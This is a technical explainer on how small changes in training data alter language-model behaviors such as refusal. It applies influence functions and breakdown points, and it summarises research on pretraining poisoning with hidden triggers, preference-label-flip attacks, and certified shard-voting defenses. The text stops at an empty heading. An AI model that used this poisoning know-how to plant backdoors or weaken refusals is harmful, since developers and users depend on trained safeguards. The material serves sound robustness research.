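# Which language model behaviors are most easily changed by small shifts in training data

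## Influence functions, breakdown points and the training of language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further on smaller datasets so that it answers questions, declines certain requests and responds in a certain manner. The training data are never entirely clean. Web pages contain errors and spam, contractors mislabel examples, and people occasionally plant documents on purpose. Changing a small part of the data alters some of a model's behaviors but barely affects others. Two measures from robust statistics can help identify the sensitive behaviors and how small a change is enough to alter them. Peter Huber and Frank Hampel pioneered this field in the 1960s to study estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. The influence function is the rate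 at which a quantity changes when a tiny amount of weight is added to one data point. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make a statistic arbitrarily wrong.

### The training stages and who can change the data

Training usually begins with pretraining. The network processes trillions of words, mostly from the web, books and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to each word that comes next. No one reads the whole corpus, and anyone who can publish a web page, edit a wiki or upload code can add text to it. The developer's engineers also change it when they filter out pages or give some sources more weight.

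Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. Contractors write some of these answers, and other models generate many more. Outsiders can access training most easily at this stage. Companies that rent out models often let customers fine-tune them on their own files, and anyone who downloads a model with public parameters can fine-tune it without asking.

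In preference training, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then either fits a second model to these choices and trains the language model to score well on it, or trains the language model directly on the pairs. Many developers now replace some of the human raters with a model that grades answers against written principles, or with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Raters, users whose thumbs-up clicks the developer collects, and whoever writes the principles can all change the data.

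### Measuring a behavior

A behavior such as refusal, the declining of a request that developers trained the model not to help with, has to become a number before anyone can say how sensitive it is. The number is the behavior rate: the fraction of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts that show the behavior. To measure it, a researcher takes a list of prompts, samples several answers to each (a model picks its words partly at random), and has a grader mark every answer 1 or 0. The grader may be a person, a keyword search or another language model with written instructions. With *m* prompts and *k* answers to each,

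$$B(D)=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g(x_i,y_{ij}),$$

where *D* is the training data, *x<sub>i</sub>* a prompt, *y<sub>ij</sub>* one of the answers to it and *g* the grader's mark. If a model refuses in 1,700 of 2,000 answers to 200 harmful requests, its refusal rate on that set is 0.85.

The standard error of such a figure would be about 0.008 if the ten answers to each request were independent, and about 0.025 if they always agreed, because the test would then amount to 200 observations. Sampling noise could therefore explain a shift of two percentage points, but not one of forty. Graders also make mistakes, such as when a search for "I can't" misses every refusal that is worded differently. Training is partly random too, so two models trained on the same data can differ. Strictly, *B*(*D*) is an average over many training runs, which almost nobody can afford for a large model.

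### The influence function and the breakdown point

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated what statisticians now call the influence function as, in essence, the first derivative of an estimator, an estimator being any rule that turns data into a number. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, give the definition in its current form. Let *F* be the distribution of the data, *T* the quantity of interest and *x* a single data point. Move a share ε of the total weight onto *x*, leave the remaining 1 − ε on *F*, and divide the resulting change in *T* by ε as ε shrinks to zero:

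$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0+}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here δ<sub>x</sub> is the distribution with all its weight on *x*. If *T* is smooth enough, a small ε changes *T* by roughly ε times the influence function. In a language model, *T* is a behavior rate, such as the refusal rate, and *x* is a training document, so the influence function measures how fast the behavior rate starts to change as that document gains weight. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all possible *x*. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, describe it as the influence of the worst outliers.

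A derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes. For large ones, *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) introduced the breakdown point, defined using a distance between probability distributions. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the more popular version in 1983, which requires only counting data points. If *m* of *n* data points are replaced with arbitrary values, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction *m*/*n* at which the replacements can push the statistic past any bound.

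The numbers 1 to 9 illustrate both measures. Their mean and median are both 5. Changing the 9 to 900 raises the mean to 104 but leaves the median at 5.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Value for the numbers 1 to 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Value after 9 becomes 900 | 104 | 5 |
| Influence function at *x* | *x* − 5 | 4.5 if *x* is above 5, −4.5 if below (smoothed data) |
| Breakdown point, nine numbers | 1/9 | 5/9 |
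| Breakdown point, very large samples | 0 | 1/2 |

The formulas behind the third row are in *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Influence* (Yatracos, 2018). For the mean, the influence of a point *x* is its distance from the mean, which is 4 for the number 9 and 895 for the number 900. Moving one ninth of the weight from 9 to 900 changes the mean by (895 − 4)/9 = 99, from 5 to 104. This influence has no limit, because *x* can be arbitrarily large. For the median, the influence is the sign of (*x* − median) divided by twice the density of the data at the median. Nine separate numbers have no density, but spreading them evenly from 0.5 to 9.5 gives a density of 1/9 and an influence of 4.5 for every point above the median. Since 9 and 900 then have the same influence, replacing one with the other doesn't change the median.

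One bad value can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/9 for these nine numbers and approaches zero as the sample grows. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's breakdown point as ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋/*n*, where the brackets mean rounding down. For nine numbers that is 5/9. The median stays between 1 and 9 as long as five of the original numbers remain, but replacing five can move it anywhere. Fewer replacements can still shift it within that range. For example, replacing the 1 with 900, instead of the 9, raises the median to 6.

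### A breakdown function for behaviors

The classical breakdown point does not fit a behavior rate. Its definition requires a quantity that can go to infinity, a condition Davies and Gather state in their first equation, but a rate must stay between 0 and 1. Even a dataset of only harmful examples can move a refusal rate of 0.85 by at most 0.85. The rate therefore never breaks down under the definition, but this is not evidence that refusals are robust. Marusic and colleagues describe a related problem in Bayesian statistics, where an estimate combines the data with a prior belief. For some combinations, even replacing every data point cannot make the result arbitrarily bad, and they consider such estimates undesirable.

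If a rate is measured by its log-odds, ln(*B*/(1 − *B*)), which go to infinity as the rate approaches 0 or 1, breakdown means a rate of exactly 0 or exactly 1. No test with 200 prompts can tell 0.999 from 1, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 would not count as breakdown. Davies and Gather describe the same problem in a time-series model with a parameter between −1 and 1. Some distances put the boundary infinitely far away, yet 100 observations generated at 0.95 are hard to distinguish from 100 generated at 0.9999.

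A better way is to name the size of the shift one cares about. The breakdown function is the smallest share or number of changed data points that moves a quantity by at least a chosen amount δ. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, use it for just this reason: they study rankings, and the distance between two rankings is bounded as well. For a behavior rate and a training set of *n* examples it reads

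$$\varepsilon^*(\delta)=\min\Big\{\tfrac{m}{n}:\ \max_{D'}\,|B(D')-B(D)|\ge\delta\Big\},$$

where *D′* runs over all datasets that differ from *D* in at most *m* examples. If no such dataset produces the shift, the value is infinite. The departure from the classical definition would hardly have troubled its inventor. Hampel later wrote that the breakdown point should be "a flexible tool adapted to the requirement of specific problems".

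Shifting the median of the numbers 1 to 9 by at least 1 takes one replacement, shifting it by 2 takes two, and so on up to 4. Any larger shift takes five. For the mean, one replacement is enough for a shift of any size. The median's breakdown point, 5/9, leaves out the smaller shifts, which are often the ones that matter in bounded problems. Goibert and colleagues examined the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees with voters on the fewest pairs of items on average. In their example with four items, changing less than 5 percent of the distribution of votes could flip more than half the pairs in this consensus. When nearly all voters agreed on one ranking, only a large change had any effect. When votes were concentrated on two rankings that differed in one neighboring pair, a very small change could shift the consensus slightly. A refusal rate may behave in the same way, with a small change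 in training data affecting borderline requests and a much larger one needed to affect blatant ones.

How easily a statistic breaks down depends as much on the starting data as on the statistic. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers, five of them equal to 1.3, and measure its spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the numbers from their own median. Changing one value from 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, and the measure falls to zero, which by convention is a breakdown. In a sample of eleven without repeated values, it takes five changes. So a breakdown function describes one behavior of one model on one body of data, and a figure from a small open model may not hold for a large commercial one.

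Experiments give an upper bound on the breakdown function. If replacing 100 fine-tuning examples lowers the refusal rate by 0.75, then the breakdown function at 0.75 is at most 100 examples. It could be far lower, since ten better-chosen examples might have had the same effect. A lower bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that an output stays the same unless more than a stated number of training examples change.

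### Adding, replacing, and how to count

Replacing an example is a stronger operation than adding one, because it removes a good example as well as inserting a bad one. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) illustrates this with the median of the numbers 2 to 6, which must stay below 5.4. The median stays below that limit after any one replacement, but a second can raise it to 6. With only additions or only deletions, it takes three changes to exceed the limit. In general, the tolerance for additions or deletions is about twice the tolerance for replacements. For the numbers 1 to 9, an attacker who can only add values needs nine huge ones to make the median arbitrarily large, compared with five by replacement.

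Whether a shift in training data adds, deletes or replaces examples matters in practice. Someone who plants pages on the web can add to a pretraining corpus but cannot delete other people's pages, while a developer who filters a corpus mostly deletes. In a fine-tuning experiment with a training set of fixed size, adding harmful examples also means removing harmless ones, and both may contribute to a change in behavior.

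The dose is the amount of changed or harmful data in a training set, expressed as a share or a count. One hundred harmful examples are 10 percent of a fine-tuning set of 1,000, 0.1 percent of a set of 100,000, and one in ten million of a corpus of a billion documents. In classical statistics, the share determines whether bad data can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the median of a million numbers, about half a million must be bad. Language models may not follow the same rule. If most of the training data affect a behavior and push it in the opposite direction from the harmful examples, the share probably matters. The count may matter more if the harmful examples concern a rare phrase that appears nowhere else, because little in the rest of the corpus counteracts them. A result that reports only the share or only the count does not show which one matters.

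### Accident and attack

Both the breakdown point and the breakdown function assume the worst possible choice of bad data, in which the errors add up. They can therefore be far too pessimistic about ordinary carelessness, which produces random errors that partly cancel. It is just as easy to underestimate the harm from a deliberate attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that methods from robust statistics primarily target random noise and outliers, whereas an attacker can craft examples that look uninfluential and affect only a very small fraction of predictions. Such an attack would hardly change an average over many prompts.

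An estimator's sensitivity also depends on the form of the attack. In the usual setting, some share of the data is bad and the rest is sound. Lai and Bayraktar instead consider an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can alter every point, within a limit on the total change. The median resists outliers better than the mean does, but it is more sensitive to this attacker. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per number on average, or 0.9 in total for the numbers 1 to 9. The attacker can move the median by 0.9 by changing only the middle number, from 5 to 5.9. The mean moves by at most 0.1, however the attacker distributes the changes. Lai and Bayraktar found a general trade-off in which the estimator least sensitive to their attacker performs poorly against outliers. A training procedure that copes well with a few blatantly bad documents may therefore still be vulnerable to slight rewording of many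 documents.

### Why the slope and the breaking dose can disagree

A behavior can have a small derivative and still flip at a low dose. The median of nine separate numbers, without the smoothing, is an example. Putting a little weight on 900 does not move the median, so its derivative is zero, but when that weight passes one tenth, the median jumps from 5 to 6. Peter Rousseeuw and Annick Leroy compared the situation to a beam with one end fixed and a stone on it, a comparison Yatracos also uses. One can predict the bend for light stones, because it is proportional to their weight, but the prediction fails past a certain weight.

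In language models, such flat starts can also come from the way log-odds convert to probabilities. Suppose each added training example shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount. The probability *p* of refusing then changes at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. A model that refuses 99% of the time will therefore look about 25 times less sensitive than one that refuses half the time, though enough of the same data will eventually bring its refusal rate down to one half too.

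Two invented curves show that the influence function and the breakdown function can rank behaviors in opposite orders. Let ε be the share of harmful examples, and let one refusal rate follow 0.95/(1 + (ε/0.01)<sup>4</sup>). Its slope at zero is zero. The rate is still 0.95 to two decimals when ε is 0.1 percent, but it has halved at 1 percent and is below 0.06 at 2 percent. Let another rate follow 0.95 − 0.10(1 − e<sup>−ε/0.001</sup>). Its slope at zero is −100, and a straight line with that slope would fall below zero before ε reached 1 percent. The rate instead levels off at 0.85, as might happen if a tenth of the prompts were borderline and the rest secure. The second behavior is therefore more fragile by the influence function, but the first is more fragile by the breakdown function at any shift larger than 0.10, because the second rate never falls that far.

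Interactions among training examples add to the gap. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that a group of related examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. For example, deleting one of a hundred near-copies of a document changes almost nothing, but deleting all hundred may remove a behavior. Measuring even the separate effects exactly can require retraining the model once for each example, which is infeasible for a large model. Data attribution, the practice of estimating how much each training example contributed to a behavior, often relies on slopes instead, and a slope alone can't be used to detect a threshold further along the curve.

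## What can be proved about small changes in training data

For a model with a smooth loss and one well-defined minimum, there is an exact formula for the slope at a dose of zero. The loss is the number that training reduces. In a language model it is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a share ε of the training data comes from a harmful distribution *Q* and the rest from a clean distribution *P*. Training then minimizes

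$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)L_P(\theta)+\varepsilon L_Q(\theta),$$

where θ is the list of the model's parameters, *L<sub>P</sub>* the average loss on clean data and *L<sub>Q</sub>* the average loss on harmful data. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the minimum for clean data alone. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove that for small ε the minimum moves by

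$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0=-\varepsilon H^{-1}g+O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The gradient gap *g* is the gradient of the harmful loss at θ<sub>0</sub> minus the gradient of the clean loss there. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises with each parameter. The gradient of the clean loss is zero at θ<sub>0</sub>, so *g* equals the gradient of the harmful loss. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, and *H*<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. The Hessian measures how sharply the clean loss curves around its minimum. The last term stands for corrections that shrink at least as fast as ε².

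The gradient of *L*<sub>ε</sub> is zero at the new minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives *H*θ′ + *g* = 0, where θ′ is the rate at which the minimum moves, and solving for θ′ gives the formula. If *Q* puts all its weight on a single document, θ′ is the influence function of the parameters at that document. Because the formula contains the inverse of the curvature, parameters move furthest in directions where the clean loss is flat. If *g* has equal components along two directions and one has a hundredth of the curvature of the other, the parameters move a hundred times as far along it.

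### Why a behavior can move while the loss looks normal

At θ<sub>0</sub> the clean loss is at the bottom of a bowl, so a small step in any direction raises it very little. Halder and colleagues show that the loss on held-out clean data rises by

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g+O(\varepsilon^3),$$

where *G* is the curvature of the held-out loss, which they assume also has its minimum at θ<sub>0</sub>. Halving the dose quarters the damage.

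Behavior rates generally follow a different rule. Halder and colleagues do not consider them, so the next step is a derivation from their formula rather than one of their results. Let *B*(θ) be an expected behavior rate, such as the refusal rate, and assume that it varies smoothly with the parameters. Putting the movement of the parameters into a first-order expansion of *B* gives

$$B(\theta_\varepsilon)-B(\theta_0)=-\varepsilon\,\nabla B(\theta_0)^\top H^{-1}g+O(\varepsilon^2),$$

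where ∇*B* is the gradient of the rate. Training brought the gradient of the loss to zero. It usually does not do the same for the gradient of the refusal rate, so the term in ε remains.

Suppose a dose of 1 percent raises the clean loss by 0.01 and lowers the refusal rate by 0.20. If the leading terms dominate, a dose of 0.1 percent raises the clean loss by 0.0001, a hundred times less, and lowers the refusal rate by 0.02, only ten times less. The loss on clean text is therefore a poor warning sign at low doses, which are the easiest to overlook.

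The formula also implies that the ranking of behaviors by how easily they change depends on the harmful data. Each behavior has its own gradient ∇*B*, and the parameter shift *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g* depends on the data. Insecure code and flattering answers move the parameters in different directions, so one dataset may affect refusals more than honesty while the other does the opposite.

The term in ε vanishes if the harmful data move the parameters only in directions that do not affect the behavior. It nearly vanishes if the behavior's rate is close to 0 or 1, where a shift in log-odds hardly changes the rate. Large networks also violate the assumptions. They have so many redundant parameters that the clean loss is almost flat in some directions, and the inverse of the curvature is very large there. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

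### Exponents measured in pretraining

Halder and colleagues tested how the loss responds in practice by training language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted poisoned chat transcripts. In each transcript, the user's message contained one unusual character ten times in a row, and the reply was either random text or a French translation of an English document. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size, trained for equally long, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a small relative rise in perplexity is about equal to the rise in loss.

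The damage roughly followed a power law, *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, in the dose ε. The exponent *a* was about 1 early in training, then fell toward 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. Under the quadratic law, it would be 2. Cutting the dose to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth if *a* is 2, to a tenth if it is 1, and only to about a third if it is 0.5. Extrapolating from a large dose with the quadratic law would therefore underestimate the damage from small doses.

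An exponent of 1 can arise because a clean model trained with limited data and time does not end up exactly at the minimum of the held-out loss. The loss has a slope there, so it changes in proportion to ε, as a behavior rate does. Fractional exponents are harder to explain. Halder and colleagues prove that if the losses are analytic (equal to their own power series near the minimum) and the minimum is well-defined, the damage can contain only whole-number powers of ε. They attribute fractional powers to heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but too common to ignore.

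Suppose a training procedure clips extreme values at a cutoff τ. A higher cutoff keeps more of the information in rare clean examples but gives poisoned examples more influence. If the error from clipping shrinks like τ<sup>−β</sup> and the error from poisoning grows like ετ<sup>γ</sup>, the two are equal when τ is ε<sup>−1/(β+γ)</sup>, and each is then of size ε<sup>β/(β+γ)</sup>. The loss grows with the square of the error, so it scales like ε<sup>2β/(β+γ)</sup>. This exponent is 1 when β and γ are equal and approaches 2 as the heavy tail disappears and β goes to infinity.

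Halder and colleagues fully worked out one case, a regression in which each example bears on only one of many coefficients and the chance that a clean value exceeds *t* is *t*<sup>−*q*</sup>. If examples vastly outnumber coefficients, clean examples dilute the poison on every coefficient, and the damage grows as ε<sup>2−2/*q*</sup>. If there are only a few examples per coefficient, most coefficients receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can dominate the coefficient it hits, and the damage grows as ε<sup>*q*/(*q*+2)</sup>. For *q* = 2 the exponents are 1 and 0.5. A rare phrase in a pretraining corpus is much like a coefficient with few examples, which fits the experimental finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

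The connection to language models is less rigorous. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as the cutoff, because training takes longest to learn the directions in which the loss is flattest. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found signs that these directions follow a heavy-tailed distribution. But they assume that training ends near the point where the accumulated effect of the poison balances the unlearned part of the clean data, and they caution that the law may not hold for arbitrarily small doses.

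They also do not address a mismatch between their formula and the experiments. At a fixed training time, their formula for the damage has terms in ε and a term in ε². If these terms are positive, an exponent fitted over any range of doses lies between 1 and 2. The formula gives exponents near 0 only if training time grows as the dose shrinks, but the experiments compared runs of about equal length. A sum of this form also produces fractional exponents without any heavy tail. The measurements are therefore good evidence against a purely quadratic law in pretraining, but much weaker evidence that heavy tails are the cause. They measure general language quality, so they provide no exponent for refusals or any other behavior.

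### Finding the examples a result depends on

The same derivatives can identify which existing examples matter most. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how much dropping a small share of the data could change the conclusions of economics papers. They call the largest possible change the maximum influence perturbation. The breakdown function for deletions is the smallest share whose removal changes the result by a chosen amount. Computing either by brute force is impractical. There are more than a billion ways to drop four data points out of 400, so trying them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

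Their approximation works as follows:

1. Give every data point a weight of 1, run the analysis, and calculate the derivative of the result with respect to each weight. This derivative is the point's score.
2. Sort the points by score. Removing points with large positive scores lowers the result, and removing those with large negative scores raises it.
3. Add up the scores from the top until the sum exceeds the change of interest, such as the change that would reverse the sign of an effect. The number of points used, divided by the total, is the estimated smallest share.
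4. Remove those points and run the analysis once more.

For example, the numbers 9, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4 have a mean of 0.6. Each number's score is its difference from the mean divided by ten, which is 0.84 for the 9 and 0.24 for the 3. The estimated mean without the 9 is therefore 0.6 − 0.84 = −0.24. Rerunning the calculation without the 9 gives −0.33, so the estimate was slightly off, but the rerun proves that removing one of the ten numbers changes the sign of the mean.

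Broderick and colleagues found that removing a single household from a Mexican microcredit trial of about 16,500 households could reverse the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Other results they examined survived the removal of 5 or even 10 percent of the data. They attribute the difference to the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of an effect relative to the spread of the scores after adjusting for sample size. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, but this ratio does not, so a large dataset does not by itself make a result robust. A model's behavior might be fragile for the same reason if it depends on a slight average tendency among many conflicting examples.

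Adding up scores can badly underestimate the effect of removing a group. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found such failures even when fitting a straight line by ordinary least squares. A point's score depends on the product of how far out it lies along the horizontal axis and its residual, the vertical gap between the point and the line. A point far to one side pulls the line toward itself, so its residual and score are small even though removing it would swing the line. Two outliers close together can also mask each other, as near-copies of a document do.

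Greedy removal avoids many of these errors. It drops the point with the largest effect, refits the line, recalculates the effects and repeats. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it was the only algorithm that never failed. But Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a five-point example where it fails. It first removes the most influential single point, which is not among the three points whose joint removal has the largest effect, and it never restores a removed point.

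Konrad and Kuschnig also found a fast exact method for regressions with one coefficient of interest. With the variables measured from their means, the effect of removing a set of points is a fraction. Its numerator is the sum of *x* times the residual over the removed points, and its denominator is the sum of *x*² over the remaining points. The algorithm starts with a guess at the largest possible value of this fraction and uses it to combine each point's contributions to the numerator and denominator into one score. It selects the *k* points with the highest scores, calculates the fraction for them, and uses the result as its next guess. When the selection stops changing, it is provably the best one. This typically took three rounds, and choosing 100,000 points out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds. In data from a microcredit trial in Mongolia, greedy removal made a wrong choice early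 on and continued to find worse sets as *k* grew.

Neural networks do not reduce to such a fraction, so researchers use approximations. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) proved how large the errors are for logistic regression, a simple model of yes-or-no outcomes. They compared the influence function with a Newton step, which also updates the curvature for the removed data. Let *n* be the number of examples, *d* the number of parameters and *k* the number of examples removed at random. Apart from logarithmic factors, the Newton step's average error is about *kd*/*n*². When *d* is much larger than *k*, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about √(*d*/*k*). With 10,000 parameters and 100 removed examples, that factor is about 10.

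The proof requires the number of parameters, *d*, to be far below √*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. A model with a billion parameters would therefore need well over 10<sup>18</sup> examples. The loss must also be convex, which means that any local minimum is a global minimum, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for random removals in larger problems, but only experiments can show how accurate influence estimates are for large language models.

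### Certificates from models that vote

None of these methods can prove that a result is robust unless the search is exact. Such a proof, called a certificate, usually requires changing how training works. The developer splits the dataset into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and decides every output by a vote among the models. Levine and Feizi introduced this method for classifiers in 2020 as Deep Partition Aggregation.

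Each example sits in one shard, so it can affect only one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single bad example gives an attacker full control of that vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so *k* changed examples cannot change the output if the lead is at least 2*k* + 1 votes. If 100 shards split 70 to 20, with the other ten votes spread among other outputs, the lead is 50 and the output is guaranteed against 24 changes. In the worst case, those 24 changes make the count 46 to 44, and one more ties it at 45. Even a unanimous vote of 100 is guaranteed against only 49 changes, however many examples each shard contains.

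Text is harder to certify than a single label because each token (a word or part of a word) depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text, and then vote on the next. The paper distinguishes two guarantees. An output is stable if no change of up to *k* training examples can alter any of its tokens, and valid if no such change can produce a specified harmful output. For example, if a model recommends cleaning a surface with bleach and water, an attack that makes the answer begin with "To" instead of "You" breaks stability but does no harm. A validity certificate can rule out advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which could injure someone.

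The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm calculates how many votes an attacker has to move to make a harmful token win. The attack that moves the fewest votes takes them from the leading token until it ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on, and gives them all to the harmful token. Suppose 100 shards give 40 votes to one token, 34 to another, 21 to a third and 5 to the harmful one. The lead is six, so stability is guaranteed for at most two moved votes. But to make the harmful token win, the attacker has to move 22 votes, 14 from the first token and 8 from the second, which leaves the harmful token with 27 votes and the others with 26, 26 and 21.

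Ghitu and Wicker tested this on tool calling, in which a model chooses an external program to carry out a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to obtain a different valid call. The theoretical maximum was 250. A certified call can still be wrong, since the ensemble picked the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the original model. On one graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though a developer with enough processors could run the models in parallel.

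They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs of answers. The data came from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers, split into 20 shards. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the first token had a certificate. First tokens matter for refusals because an answer that begins with "Sorry" usually continues very differently from one that begins with "Sure".

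| Model | Stable, 1 change | Stable, 5 changes | Stable, 9 changes | Valid, 5 changes | Valid, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6 | 70.2 | 45.5 | 99.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3 | 45.2 | 9.6 | 98.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8 | 67.4 | 22.5 | 95.6 | 38.6 |

With 20 shards, a vote is guaranteed to withstand nine changes only if it is unanimous. All 20 Gemma models agreed on the first token for fewer than one prompt in ten. On average, the guarantee covered only about the first six tokens of an answer against one change, and less than one token against nine.

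These percentages also limit how far a behavior rate can move. If changing one example is certain to leave the first token the same on 94.6 percent of prompts, it can alter that token on at most 5.4 percent. The share of answers that begin with an apology can then move by at most 5.4 percentage points. The true limit may be lower, since an attacker has to use the same few examples against every prompt. Ghitu and Wicker account for this with a joint calculation over batches of 100 prompts, which raises the share of prompts with a valid first token after nine changes to at least 92 percent for all three models.

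They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO, but the evidence is thin. Their main experiments use the two methods on different tasks and models, with 500 shards for one method and 20 for the other. Separately trained models are also more likely to agree on which of 150 tools to call than on how to begin an open-ended answer, regardless of the training method.

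All of these certificates apply only to the ensemble's vote. They don't cover an ordinary model trained on the whole dataset, in which every example affects the same parameters. The models in each ensemble also started from the same pretrained model, so the certificates cover only changes to the fine-tuning data. A poisoned document in the pretraining corpus could affect every vote. To cover pretraining data too, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of models separately, each on a small part of the corpus.

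### How many preference labels an attacker has to flip

Some bounds exist for preference training of a single model without a vote, but they rely on strong simplifications. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who flips labels in a DPO dataset, so that training treats the worse of two answers as the better one. They assume a log-linear model, in which each combination of prompt and answer has a fixed feature vector ψ of length at most 1, and the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(ψ·θ). Training adjusts only θ, which is similar to training only the last layer of a neural network.

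In this model, each flip changes the gradient of the loss by a fixed amount. Let Δψ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other, and let *h* be the number that DPO increases to make the model favor the preferred answer. The pair contributes −βσ(−*h*)Δψ to the gradient before the flip and βσ(*h*)Δψ after it, where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant set by the developer. Since σ(*h*) and σ(−*h*) add up to 1, the difference is βΔψ, whatever the current parameters are.

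The length of this vector is at most 2β. Training ends at a chosen target only if the flips together cancel the gradient of the clean loss at that target. If that gradient has length Γ, the attacker needs at least Γ/(2β) flips, which is 50 for β = 0.1 and Γ = 10. An attacker who only needs to come close to the target may need slightly fewer.

Fifty flips are enough only if they all push in the same direction at full strength. Yang and colleagues prove a stricter condition that depends on how similar the directions are. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, the combined push of *K* flips is at most 2β√*K*, so the same attack takes at least 2,500 flips. An attack that meets their conditions may still be impossible, because the comparisons in the dataset may not contain the right directions.

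The minimum number of flips also depends on the size of the dataset. The loss in this analysis is a sum over comparisons, so including every comparison twice roughly doubles both Γ and the minimum number of flips. The share of flipped labels therefore matters more than the count in this setting. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping labels. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. This holds even though the attacker knows the whole training setup and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. The paper's bounds also suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model under attack than training with a separate reward model does, especially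 if the attacker's target is far from that model.

A developer can use the fixed effect of a flip for defense as well. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, point out that the length of βΔψ is the same whichever answer carries the winning label. The developer can therefore calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false, remove the *K* comparisons with the largest values, and train on the rest. If the attacker flipped at most *K* of *N* labels, the gradient differs from that of clean training by no more than

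$$\frac{4\beta K}{N}+\frac{2\beta K}{N-K}.$$

The first part covers the good data that is removed, and the second covers the flips that remain. If *K* is 1 percent of *N*, the total is about 0.06β. Dividing this total by the smallest curvature of the loss gives a bound on how far the final parameters can move, which can be very loose when the loss is nearly flat in some direction. Removing comparisons changes the model even when nobody has attacked the data.

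Both the minimum number of flips and this defense depend on the features staying fixed. When a developer trains a whole neural network, the effect of a flipped label changes with the parameters, so an attacker or a defender can't calculate each flip's effect once in advance and add up the results.

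## Sensitivity estimated from a trained model without retraining

A developer who has already trained a model can estimate how one more document would change its behavior without training it again. The estimate applies the slope formula for small doses to the finished model. For a behavior score *f* and a training document *z*, it is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

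where *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on the document and *H* is again the curvature of the overall loss.

The score *f* has to vary smoothly with the parameters, and a grader's marks of 0 or 1 on sampled answers do not. Researchers therefore usually use the log-probability the model gives to one fixed answer as *f*, such as a particular refusal of a particular request. This can mislead, because the model may become less likely to use that wording and still refuse just as often in other words.

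### Approximating the curvature

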